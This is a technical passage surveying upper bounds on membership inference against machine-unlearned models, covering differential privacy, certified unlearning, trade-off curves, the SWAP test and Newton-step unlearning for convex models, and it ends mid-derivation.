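# Upper bounds on membership inference against unlearned models

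## Membership inference, unlearning and differential privacy: the basic definitions

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training records no longer influence it. Retraining from scratch without those records achieves this, but for a large model it usually takes too much computation to be practical, and less demanding methods may leave a trace of the deleted records. In a membership inference attack, an attacker looks for such a trace to guess whether a given record was in the model's training data. Upper bounds on membership inference are theorems that limit how much better than random guessing any attacker can do, even with methods not yet invented.

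Much of the motive for unlearning comes from law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete both former users' data and the models derived from it. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, read this decision as a sign that companies must retrain after deletions. Membership can also be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

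### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned the attack into a game between a data owner and an attacker:

1. The owner draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The owner flips a fair coin in secret.
3. On heads, the owner hands the attacker a record picked at random from the training set. On tails, the attacker gets a fresh record from the population.
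4. The attacker, who also has the model and knows the population and the size of the training set, guesses how the coin fell.

The record alone gives nothing away, since a record from the training set and a fresh one follow the same distribution. Any edge over guessing has to come from the model. Yeom and colleagues measure this edge by the membership advantage, 2 · Pr[correct guess] − 1. The coin is fair, so the probability of a correct guess is the average of the true positive rate (the share of members the attacker calls members) and one minus the false positive rate (the share of non-members the attacker calls members). Substituting gives

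advantage = true positive rate − false positive rate.

Suppose an attacker faces 100 members and 100 non-members. The figures below are invented, but they show how the measure behaves.

| Attack | Members called members | Non-members called members | Correct guesses | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| Always guesses "member" | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| Fairly good | 70 | 20 | 75% | 0.50 |
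| Very cautious | 10 | 0 | 55% | 0.10 |
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

The cautious attack scores badly, although every one of its ten accusations is right. Trade-off curves, defined further down, exist to catch such cases.

The game changes slightly for unlearning. In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) randomly split a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set that isn't used in training. The owner trains on the retain and forget sets, unlearns the forget set, and then gives the attacker records from either the forget set or the test set. They average the attacker's advantage over all possible splits because, on a single split, the forget set might hold easier records than the test set, and an attack could then appear to succeed even against a model trained on neither. Across all splits, each record is in the forget set as often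 as in the test set, so these differences cancel and every attacker has an advantage of exactly zero against a model retrained from scratch on the retain set.

### Why the best advantage is a distance between distributions

A proof of an upper bound should assume an attacker who knows as much as possible. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2022) analyses a version of the game in which the attacker chooses the whole dataset and one extra record. The owner flips the coin to decide whether to include the extra record in training, then gives the attacker the trained model. The attacker knows everything except the result of the coin flip and the randomness of training.

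Let P be the distribution of the model in the world without the record and Q its distribution in the world with it. A deterministic attack is a set of models on which the attacker answers "member". Its true positive rate is the probability of that set under Q, its false positive rate is the probability of the set under P, and its advantage is the first rate minus the second. Randomising the answer does not help, because a randomised attack is an average of deterministic attacks, at least one of which does as well. The best possible advantage is therefore the largest such difference over all sets, which is the definition of the total variation distance between P and Q.

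In a simple example, a training algorithm can produce only three models, a, b and c. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 without the record, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 with it. An attacker who answers "member" only on seeing c has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Answering "member" on b as well raises the true and false positive rates equally, so the advantage doesn't change, while adding a reduces it to zero. The maximum is therefore 0.3, and the attacker reaches it by answering "member" whenever the model is more probable with the record than without it. This is a likelihood-ratio test, and *Parameters or Privacy* (2022) derives the same rule for an attacker who sees a single prediction.

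Computing something from the model cannot increase the total variation distance, so an upper bound proved for an attacker who has the model's parameters also holds for one who can only query the model.

If training is deterministic, any change the record makes to the model, however small, gives an advantage of 1, because P puts all its probability on one model and Q puts all of its on another. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) describes a linear model in which each training record affects only its own weight, which is zero if the record was absent and non-zero if it was present. An unlearning method that shrinks this weight almost to zero produces parameters very close to those of a model trained without the record, but the non-zero weight still reveals that the record was there.

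Noise makes the two distributions overlap. Suppose the record shifts one weight by an amount Δ and the owner adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. With μ = Δ/σ, the total variation distance is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The best attacker's advantage is 0.20 when σ is twice Δ (μ = 0.5), 0.38 when they are equal, and 0.87 when σ is a third of Δ.

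### Exact and approximate unlearning

An unlearning request specifies a forget set, the training records to delete. The remaining records form the retain set, and the retrained model is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Unlearning is exact if the unlearned model has the same distribution as the retrained model.

For some simple models, exact unlearning takes little computation. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of an average, which can be updated by subtracting the deleted values from the stored total and dividing by the new count. If the data are 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the owner of the 8 asks for deletion, the average changes from 5 to 4. Averaging only 2, 4 and 6 from the start gives the same output, so no noise is needed. But Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making AI Forget You* that for many standard models, only retraining on all the remaining data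 removes a record completely.

Approximate unlearning allows the model to differ somewhat from the retrained model so that unlearning is faster. The term covers methods with a proven limit on this difference and methods without one, such as continuing to train on the retain set in the hope that the influence of the other data fades.

An unlearned model can succeed in this sense and still get the deleted records right. A model retrained without a certain photograph of a cat may well recognise the cat, because it has learned from other cats, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) stresses that the unlearned model should then recognise it too. Conversely, *Position* (2026) objects to calling interventions "unlearning" if they only alter a language model's outputs. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls the retrained model the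 de facto gold standard but questions whether imitating it should be the goal. Nearly all the theorems on membership inference use the retrained model, or a close variant of it, as the standard of comparison.

### Differential privacy and certified unlearning

Both guarantees rest on one notion of closeness. Two random outputs X and Y are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set T of possible outcomes,

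Pr[X ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ T] + δ,

and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an event that has probability 10% under one distribution has at most about 11.1% under the other. The δ term lets the ratio fail on events of small probability. Setting both parameters to zero makes the distributions identical, which in the unlearning case is exact unlearning.

Let A be the training algorithm, U the unlearning algorithm, D the dataset and F the forget set, so that D∖F is the retain set. Let Ā be a reference algorithm that has access only to the retain set.

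| | Differential privacy (DP) | Certified unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms covered | Training A | Training A followed by unlearning U |
| Outputs that must be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable | A(D) and A(D′) | U(A(D), D, F) and Ā(D∖F) |
| For all | Datasets D and D′ that differ in one record | Datasets D and permitted forget sets F |
| Records protected | Every record in the dataset | The forget set |

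DP compares two training runs, whereas certified unlearning compares an unlearned model with a reference model for the same retain set. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, describe this as treating the forget set as private and the retain set as public. So an unlearning certificate does not protect people whose records are in the retain set.

Papers define the reference differently. Guo and colleagues use retraining itself, Ā = A, while Sekhari and colleagues train on the retain set and then run the unlearning algorithm with an empty request. The second definition allows noise to be added at the unlearning step, on both sides of the comparison, so the original model doesn't need it. The first requires the training algorithm itself to be random, which somewhat reduces accuracy even if nobody ever requests a deletion. Koloskova and colleagues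 require only that some suitable reference algorithm exist, which allows either choice.

A model trained with DP already satisfies certified unlearning for one record even if U does nothing, because its distribution is close to that of a model trained without the record. The converse does not hold, and Guo and colleagues give the nearest-neighbour classifier as a counterexample. It labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored record, so deleting a record unlearns it exactly, but the classifier is not differentially private. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) explain in *Less Noise, Same Certificate* that unlearning, unlike DP, has to hide only the data the owner removed, not the data that remains.

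### Trade-off curves

A single number for the advantage doesn't show how an attacker's errors divide between missed members and non-members wrongly labelled as members. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) uses a trade-off curve that shows both kinds of error. For two distributions P and Q, the curve gives the lowest false negative rate (one minus the true positive rate) that any test can reach at each false positive rate α. If P and Q are identical, the curve is the straight line 1 − α. The further the curve falls below that line, the easier the distributions are to tell apart. The largest vertical gap between the line and the curve is the total variation distance between P and Q.

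For the Gaussian example above, the curve is Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ). With noise equal to the shift, μ = 1, it gives these values:

| False positive rate | Lowest false negative rate | Highest true positive rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.908 | 0.092 | 0.082 |
| 0.10 | 0.611 | 0.389 | 0.289 |
| 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.691 | 0.383 |
| 0.50 | 0.159 | 0.841 | 0.341 |

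The attacker with the highest advantage, 0.383, wrongly flags almost a third of non-members. The attacker in the top row has an advantage of only 0.017, but flags members 18 times as often as non-members, so with equal numbers of each, about 95% of the flagged records are members. This is why *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) concludes that advantage alone is not a reliable measure of leakage.

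An (ε, δ) guarantee is itself a statement about the curve. Two distributions are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable exactly when their trade-off curve never falls below

max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)},

a boundary made of straight segments. The formulas that convert ε and δ into a maximum advantage come from this boundary.

### What a bound has to fix

A bound such as "advantage at most 0.1" is meaningful only if we know what the attacker sees. The definitions above assume that only the unlearned model is released, so they don't cover an attacker who also kept a copy of the original model. Some proofs still hold when the attacker has a good deal of extra knowledge. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) let the attacker know the model's initial weights and the order in which training went through the data, and hide only the remaining randomness,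 such as the added noise.

The choice of the two worlds matters just as much. Some definitions compare training with and without a record, while others compare training with the record and with a substitute for it. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that a bound for the first comparison can double when applied to the second, since a substitution is a removal followed by an addition. A similar doubling can occur in unlearning. A certificate with δ = 0 guarantees that the unlearned model is within ε of the reference. But in the alternative world of Tu and colleagues' game, the owner trained on and then unlearned *other* records, and two unlearned models that are each within ε of the same reference may be 2ε apart.

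Both kinds of comparison also assume that the rest of the data stays the same, which may not hold for real data. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, used a clustering algorithm to split a dataset into members and non-members, so that members resembled one another. They found that standard attacks could then identify members perfectly even when training was differentially private. This does not contradict the theorem, because DP limits what one record contributes, and here the attacker could learn about a record from the many similar records in the training set. The same problem arises with deletion when one patient's record is deleted but those of similar patients from the same hospital remain.

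The basic certificate covers any permitted forget set fixed in advance, but deletion requests that depend on already published models need separate proofs. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for certain tasks, an attacker who controls very few records can use deletion requests to reconstruct almost all the others, even under perfect retraining.

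Finally, a bound has to state how many deleted records it covers. The DP guarantee is defined for one record, and it weakens quickly when extended to several (group privacy). Dong and colleagues prove that a Gaussian guarantee with parameter μ for one record implies one with parameter kμ for k records. With μ = 0.5, the advantage is therefore at most 0.20 for one record, but the limit rises to 0.87 for a group of six. Sekhari and colleagues include a maximum number of deletions, m, in their definition of unlearning, while Koloskova and colleagues apply one ε and δ to forget sets of any size.

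## How a certificate turns into a bound on the attacker's advantage

An unlearning certificate gives an ε and a δ, while an attacker's success is measured by a pair of error rates. A few lines of algebra convert ε and δ into a bound on those error rates. Researchers first worked out this algebra for differentially private training, and most of it also applies to unlearning.

### Bounds for differentially private training

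In the membership game, an attack amounts to a set of models on which the attacker answers "member". DP limits how much more probable that set can be with the record than without it. It also limits the complementary set, on which the attacker answers "non-member". With TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, this gives two inequalities:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

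Yeom and colleagues proved that for δ = 0 the advantage is at most e^ε − 1. Their argument amounts to subtracting 1 − TPR from both sides of the second inequality, which gives TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1) · (1 − TPR), and then replacing the last factor with 1. This makes the bound loose, because that factor equals 1 only when the attacker never recognises a member, and such an attacker has no advantage. Above ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 the bound exceeds 1, so every attacker satisfies it.

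Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, started from the first inequality instead. It implies FPR ≥ e^(−ε) · (TPR − δ), so the advantage is at most (1 − e^(−ε)) · TPR + δ · e^(−ε). Setting TPR to 1 gives their bound, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ), which stays below 1 however large ε is. This bound is still loose, because the second inequality requires an attacker who flags every member to also flag at least a fraction 1 − δ of the non-members, so the advantage at TPR = 1 is at most δ.

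Humphries and colleagues used both inequalities at once. Adding them gives

1 + (TPR − FPR) ≤ e^ε · (1 − (TPR − FPR)) + 2δ,

and solving for the advantage gives

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

For δ = 0, the right-hand side equals tanh(ε/2), which is about ε/2 at small ε, half of what the other two formulas give. The δ term has little effect here. At ε = 1, for example, a δ of 10⁻⁵ raises the bound by about 0.000005.

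No smaller upper bound can be derived from ε and δ alone, because a simple program reaches this one. With probability δ, the program reveals whether the record is in the data and marks the answer as certain. Otherwise it gives an unmarked answer, which is correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). For ε = 1 and δ = 0, the answer is correct 73.1% of the time, and an attacker who relies on it has an advantage of 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462, exactly the bound. Ünsal (2024), in *Chernoff Information as a Privacy Constraint for Adversarial Classification and Membership Advantage*, also lists (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) as the tightest known bound for δ = 0. Ünsal's own bound, which comes from a measure of how fast a tester's errors shrink with more observations, equals 1 − e^(−ε), the same as Erlingsson and colleagues' bound at δ = 0.

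Training a model with added noise rarely resembles that program, so the bound can be far above what an attacker could achieve. If the guarantee is a Gaussian trade-off curve with parameter μ, the advantage is at most 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, the distance between two Gaussians given earlier. An attacker achieves this bound by placing a threshold halfway between the two means.

When the noise distribution is known, it is better to compute the attacker's advantage from the curve than from ε and δ. *Bounding Membership Inference* (Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) considers a single training step on a model with one weight, which one record can move by at most 1. It calculates that Gaussian noise with standard deviation 4.0412 is enough for (1, 10⁻⁵)-DP. Then μ = 1/4.0412 ≈ 0.247, so the best attacker has an advantage of 0.098. Someone who knew only that ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ could guarantee only that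 the advantage is at most 0.462.

### The same bound for a deleted record

Now suppose that an owner trains on a dataset containing record x, unlearns x and publishes the result. An attacker wants to tell this model from one whose owner never had x. Take the retrained model as the reference. The certificate then says that the unlearned and retrained models are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable, which is all that the derivation above used. If TPR now stands for the share of unlearned models that the attacker labels "trained on x, then deleted", and FPR for the share of retrained models with the same label, the two inequalities hold as before. So does the bound:

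advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, the advantage is at most 0.245. If both histories are equally likely, the attacker guesses correctly at most 62% of the time.

The same formula applies to a whole forget set, as long as the certificate covers sets of that size. The attacker then has to tell whether the model was trained on all of these records and then unlearned them, or was never trained on any of them. DP training gives a guarantee for one record, and extending it to a set through group privacy makes ε grow with the size of the set.

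### The unlearning sample inference game

An attacker may instead want to know whether a particular record was among those the model has unlearned. Tu and colleagues formalise this as the unlearning sample inference game, the game with random retain, forget and test sets described earlier. The forget and test sets are the same size, and a parameter α fixes the share of the training data that the owner must unlearn.

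After unlearning, the attacker receives the model and can request many records. They all come from one set, either the forget set or the test set, and the attacker has to say which. The attacker can combine weak evidence from many records to decide. Tu and colleagues give the example of images from one web page, which are likely to be either all in the training data or all absent from it. The game can also sample sensitive records more often than others.

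They illustrate the need to average over splits with six records and an attack that gives each one a score. On a model retrained without any of the six, the scores are 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. The attack answers "forget set" for scores of at least 0.5, so it flags records 1, 5 and 6 although the model has seen none of them. Two imperfect unlearning methods leave a trace that raises the score of every deleted record, one by 0.1 and the other by 0.2. The attack's advantage on two opposite splits is:

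| Model | Records 1–3 deleted | Records 4–6 deleted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Trace of 0.1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Trace of 0.2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An evaluator who deleted only records 4–6 would find the same advantage for all three models. The average ranks them correctly.

The proof that retraining gives zero advantage uses the same swap, pairing each split into retain, forget and test sets R, F and T with the split in which F and T trade places. A retrained model depends only on R, so its distribution is the same in both splits. The attacker therefore gets as many false positives in one split as true positives in the other.

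A real dataset has too many splits to run the game on all of them, so Tu and colleagues propose the SWAP test, which uses only one random split and its swapped partner. This pair is enough to give retraining an advantage of zero. Two independently chosen splits would not guarantee this, because some records would probably land in the forget set both times and others in the test set both times. An attacker with a memorised list of these records could keep asking for records until one on the list appeared and then answer correctly without looking at the model, so the measured advantage would be 1 even against retraining.

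The proofs also require the splits to be uniformly random. Tu and colleagues note that their theorems do not readily extend to choices such as deleting every image of one class.

### The factor of two

For an unlearning method with an (ε, δ) certificate, Tu and colleagues prove that every attacker in this game satisfies

advantage ≤ 2 · (1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)).

The expression in the outer brackets equals (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), so the bound is twice that of Humphries and colleagues.

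The bound doubles because the certificate compares an unlearned model with a retrained one, but the attacker in this game never sees a retrained model. The proof therefore uses the retrained model as an intermediate step. Replacing the unlearned model with the retrained one changes the attacker's true positive rate and false positive rate by at most the single bound each. The average advantage against the retrained model is zero, so the advantage against the unlearned model is at most twice the single bound.

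For δ = 0, the bound reaches 1 when 2(e^ε − 1) = e^ε + 1, or ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The theorem gives no useful bound at or above this value.

A tighter bound follows from comparing the two swapped splits directly. The derivation in the rest of this subsection is this text's own and does not come from Tu and colleagues. Take δ = 0 and fix R, F and T. Write a(F) for the probability that the attacker answers "forget set" when the model has unlearned F and the records shown come from F, and a(T) for the same model with records from T. Let b(F) and b(T) be the corresponding probabilities for the swapped split, where the model has unlearned T. The advantage is a(F) − a(T) in the first split and b(T) − b(F) in the second. Their average is

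½ · [a(F) − b(F)] + ½ · [b(T) − a(T)].

Within each bracket the records are the same and only the model differs. Both models are within a factor e^ε of the model retrained on R, for every event, so they are within a factor e^(2ε) of each other. Putting 2ε into the bound of Humphries and colleagues limits each bracket to

(e^(2ε) − 1)/(e^(2ε) + 1) = tanh(ε).

The average over the pair is then at most tanh(ε), and so is the average over all pairs. This bound is lower than the theorem's for every ε above zero, and it always stays below 1, so it is never vacuous. At ε = 1, it is 0.762, while the theorem's bound is 0.924.

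It can be lowered once more, because two distributions that are both close to a third must overlap more than two arbitrary distributions 2ε apart. Every possible model is at least e^(−ε) times as probable under either unlearned distribution as it is under retraining. Now take the smaller of the two unlearned probabilities for each possible model and add these up. The sum is at least e^(−ε). The total variation distance is one minus this sum, so

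advantage ≤ 1 − e^(−ε),

which is 0.632 at ε = 1. With δ above zero, the same steps give 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − 2δ).

When δ = 0, the bound of 1 − e^(−ε) cannot be improved without more assumptions. Suppose the dataset consists of two records, and the owner trains on one of them and then unlearns it. A retrained model outputs each record with probability ½, while the unlearned model outputs the deleted one with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2. This satisfies the certificate, and an attacker who guesses that the output record is the deleted one has an advantage of exactly 1 − e^(−ε).

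### Which reference the certificate uses

The theorem of Tu and colleagues uses the retrained model as its reference, but the proof only requires that the reference model's distribution depend on the retain set and on nothing in the forget or test set. The other references described earlier, from Sekhari and colleagues (an empty request) and Koloskova and colleagues (any suitable algorithm), also meet this requirement. All the bounds for the game therefore hold for these certificates too, provided the reference algorithm stays the same when the forget set changes.

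The choice of reference matters more for the earlier question of whether the owner trained on x and deleted it or never had it. If the reference is retraining, the bound applies to an owner who trains without x and publishes the result. If the reference is unlearning with an empty request, the bound applies only if that owner also runs the unlearning step before publishing.

Suppose training computes an exact average and unlearning adds noise to it. If an owner who never had x publishes the average without noise, an attacker who knows the other records can compute their average, see that it matches the published value exactly, and conclude that no unlearning took place. The attacker's advantage is then 1, even though the certificate is still valid. To get the protection, the owner must add the noise every time, even when there is nothing to delete.

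If the reference can be any algorithm that never sees the forget set, it may produce models that no owner would publish. A more realistic comparison is between an owner who trains on x and then unlearns it, and one who trains without x and runs the unlearning algorithm with an empty request. The certificate can bound this comparison indirectly if it covers empty requests and uses the same reference algorithm for both owners, because each published model is then within ε of the same reference model. For δ = 0, the overlap argument above limits the attacker's advantage to 1 − e^(−ε), whereas a certificate that compares the two published models directly gives the smaller bound tanh(ε/2). At ε = 0.5, these bounds are 0.393 and 0.245.

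### The bounds in numbers

The table gives the highest advantage that each formula allows for δ = 0. "Empty" marks values above 1.

| Formula | What the attacker must tell apart | ε = 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^ε − 1 (Yeom and colleagues) | Record in or out, DP training | 0.105 | 0.649 | empty | empty | empty |
| 1 − e^(−ε) (Erlingsson and colleagues) | Record in or out, DP training | 0.095 | 0.393 | 0.632 | 0.865 | 0.993 |
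| tanh(ε/2) (Humphries and colleagues) | Record in or out, DP training; or deleted and never used | 0.050 | 0.245 | 0.462 | 0.762 | 0.987 |
| 2 · tanh(ε/2) (Tu and colleagues) | Forget set and test set | 0.100 | 0.490 | 0.924 | empty | empty |
| tanh(ε), from swapped splits | Forget set and test set | 0.100 | 0.462 | 0.762 | 0.964 | >0.999 |
| 1 − e^(−ε), from the overlap | Forget set and test set | 0.095 | 0.393 | 0.632 | 0.865 | 0.993 |
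| 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, with μ in place of ε | Two Gaussians | 0.040 | 0.197 | 0.383 | 0.683 | 0.988 |

The last row can't be compared directly with the others, because μ and ε measure different things. In Thudi and colleagues' example, a μ of 0.247 went with an ε of 1.

At ε = 0.1, any of these bounds guarantees strong protection, and the choice of formula makes little practical difference. At ε = 1, the choice determines whether one can rule out an attacker who is right 75% of the time (an advantage of 0.5). By ε = 5, even the best formula based on ε allows for an attacker who is almost always right, so protection has to come from something the formula leaves out, such as the actual shape of the noise or the limits of real attacks.

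### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Tu and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, with a type of neural network called ResNet. They knew of no certified unlearning method for such networks, so they relied on the fact that a DP model satisfies a certificate even if the owner unlearns nothing. They trained with δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 50, 150 or 600, and once without DP. The forget set was 10% of the training data. They then ran the SWAP test with several known attacks and kept the strongest result. Converted into advantages, their figures are:

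| Treatment of the forget set | ε = 50 | ε = 150 | ε = 600 | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.068 | 0.413 |
| Retraining | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

The attacker's advantage under retraining is close to zero throughout, as expected from the symmetry argument. Without unlearning, the advantage rises with ε, which Tu and colleagues present as support for their bound.

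However, the theorem gives no useful bound at any of these budgets. At ε = 50 it allows an advantage of almost 2, and even the single-record bound differs from 1 by only about 4 · 10⁻²². These values of ε also apply to a single record, while the game deletes a tenth of the training data, and group privacy gives a much larger ε for a group of that size. No result could have violated the bound, so the experiment tests only whether looser privacy goes with more leakage.

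The low figures at ε = 50 also do not prove that the models are safe. All the attacks judged each record separately, although the game lets an attacker combine evidence from many records. Tu and colleagues partly attribute the moderate advantage of 0.413 without DP or unlearning to the weakness of current attacks.

Averaging over swapped splits made a practical difference. The trend disappeared when attacks were scored by the area under the ROC curve, a common summary of performance over all thresholds. For models with no unlearning, the area was 0.549 at ε = 50 and 0.546 at ε = 600, which would suggest slightly less leakage under the weaker guarantee.

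### Rare but reliable accusations

A bound on the advantage does little to rule out an attacker who accuses very few people and is usually right. The first of the two inequalities, which Erlingsson and colleagues take from earlier work by Hall and colleagues, addresses this case directly:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

At a false positive rate of 0.1% with ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker can correctly identify at most 0.27% of members. Raising δ to 10⁻⁵ barely changes this limit. But if the attacker lowers the false positive rate to one in a million, the same δ makes up most of the limit on the true positive rate, which is then about 12.7 in a million. That is nearly 13 times the false positive rate, compared with 2.7 times when δ = 0.

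The inequality also holds for a certificate when the attacker must tell a deleted record from one that was never used. In the game of Tu and colleagues with δ = 0, the two models in each swapped pair are up to 2ε apart, so the factor becomes e^(2ε).

Whether an accusation is credible also depends on how likely membership was in the first place. Thudi and colleagues study precision, the share of "member" answers that are correct. They assume that each record enters the training set independently with a known probability p, and prove that under DP with δ = 0

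precision ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−ε) · (1 − p)/p).

Observing the model can multiply the attacker's prior odds of membership by at most e^ε. With p = 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99. At ε = 2, they rise to at most 7.4 to 99, a probability of 6.9%. The bound is tight if the DP inequality is tight for every pair of datasets that differ in the record. With p = 50%, the bound gives the same limit on the attacker's accuracy as the result of Humphries and colleagues.

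| Highest possible value for δ = 0 | ε = 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.16% | 0.27% | 0.74% | 14.8% |
| Precision if half of the candidates are members | 52.5% | 62.2% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Precision if 1% of the candidates are members | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60.0% |

At ε = 5, the upper bound on the advantage is 0.987, which is almost no limit. But an attacker who initially puts the probability of membership at 1% still can't raise it above 60%.

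For unlearning, p is the prior probability that the owner trained on the record and later deleted it. If the attacker knows that one person in a hundred asked for deletion, a certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 0 keeps the attacker less than 3% certain that any particular person's record was trained on and deleted. This assumes that the attacker would otherwise be looking at the reference model.

When δ is above zero, precision has no general upper bound below 100%. Thudi and colleagues show this with the one-weight model described above. A record whose presence pushes the weight down is in the training set with probability 50%, and the attacker answers "member" only if the published weight lies below some threshold. As the threshold is lowered, precision comes arbitrarily close to 100%, even though the training satisfies (1, 10⁻⁵)-DP. But to reach 90% precision, the threshold must be so low that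 the attack catches fewer than one member in 10¹⁷.

Thudi and colleagues therefore restore the bound by requiring a minimum true positive rate. This works because δ affects precision only through the ratio δ/TPR in the inequality at the start of this subsection. If an attack identifies at least 1% of members and δ is 10⁻⁵, the ratio is at most 0.001 and the figures in the table barely change.

They also propose using the precision bound to define unlearning. A model would count as having unlearned a record if the probability that the record was never in the training set is high enough, say at least 80%. With p = 1% and ε = 2, the bound guarantees at least 93% for one record. For several records these probabilities multiply, so the model's owner could ignore up to three deletion requests and still meet the 80% threshold. This gives the owner plausible deniability, but much of it comes from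 the low prior. The record may still influence the model, which a comparison with retraining is meant to rule out.

### Records that resemble one another

All of these formulas assume that the other data stay the same, and Humphries and colleagues explain where the argument fails when records depend on each other. With independent records, an attacker who learns that x was in the training set learns nothing about the rest of the set. The training sets with and without x then differ in a single record, and DP keeps the probability ratio below e^ε. If records are dependent, the presence of x makes similar records more likely, so the two training sets differ in many records.

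In the extreme case, all n training records are copies of one another. Exchanging x for another record then means exchanging all n, and DP only bounds the ratio of output probabilities by e^(nε). With ε = 0.1, an attacker's advantage is at most 0.05 for a single independent record, but the limit rises to tanh(5), or 0.9999, for 100 copies.

Milder forms of dependence are common. Humphries and colleagues trained models on heart patients from one hospital and used patients from three other hospitals as non-members. The attacks did clearly better than when both groups came from a mixture of all four hospitals. The same happened with two extracts from the 1994 US census prepared by different researchers, where even a small ε did little to stop the leakage.

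Another test varied the share of men in the training set while keeping the non-members half men and half women. A model trained only on women with ε = 0.01 leaked about as much as a model trained on balanced data without privacy protection. When men dominated the training set, the attacks sometimes did worse than guessing, because the model found women's incomes easier to predict. The attacks were standard and did not deliberately use these patterns, so an attacker who exploited them could well do better.

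Erlingsson and colleagues give an even simpler case. If every training image begins with a 0 pixel and every test image with a 1 pixel, an attacker can tell the two sets apart perfectly, no matter how private the training was. The advantage measured in such a test reflects how someone chose the data and does not show that the model leaks.

Dependence between records is a more serious problem for unlearning certificates than for DP. DP with ε = 0 makes the model independent of all its training data, so an attacker learns nothing from it even if the records are copies of one another. An unlearning certificate with ε = 0 and δ = 0 guarantees only that the model is equivalent to a retrained one, which still reflects the retain set. If the training data had 100 copies of a record and the owner perfectly unlearns one, the model can still reveal that record's contents through the other 99.

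In the earlier example, the patient's hospital keeps similar records, so an attacker who recognises the hospital from the model may correctly infer that the deleted record was once in the training data. This inference gives the attacker no advantage in Tu and colleagues' game, because the forget and test records come from the same random split of one dataset and the retain set favours neither. A real attacker compares the patient with people from other hospitals, and the certificate does not bound the attacker's advantage in that comparison.

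## Convex models: a Newton step plus noise

All the bounds so far require a certificate. Tu and colleagues knew of no certified unlearning method for their networks, so they had to use a certificate from DP training. For linear models with a convex loss, the unlearning step itself can provide one. Guo and colleagues correct the trained model with a single Newton step, which removes most of the deleted record's influence, and hide the rest with random noise.

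### Close parameters can still reveal a record

Noise can be necessary even when the correction is very accurate. In the regression example of Guo and colleagues described earlier, record i has the target i and an input vector that is 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, so it affects only weight i. If record i is absent, the regulariser (a penalty on large weights) holds weight i at exactly zero. Any nonzero value left in weight i after the correction therefore reveals that the model was trained on record i.

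With five such records, squared loss and a light penalty, the third weight is about 2.93. Suppose the owner of record 3 asks for deletion, and an unlearning method shrinks this weight to 0.001 and gets the other four exactly right. The result is within 0.001 of the retrained model, yet the attacker's advantage is 1, and shrinking the weight to a billionth would not lower it. But if the model owner adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to every weight, whether or not the record was ever in the training data, the advantage falls to 0.04, because it then depends on the remaining distance relative to the noise.

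### The Newton update

Guo and colleagues consider models that minimise

L(w) = Σ ℓ(wᵀxᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2) · ‖w‖²,

where w is the vector of weights, ℓ is a convex loss, the sum runs over the n training records and λ sets the strength of the regulariser. At the minimiser w*, the gradient of L is zero because the contributions of the records cancel. Taking away the last record upsets this balance. The gradient of the remaining loss at w* is then −Δ, with

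Δ = λw* + ∇ℓ(w*ᵀxₙ, yₙ).

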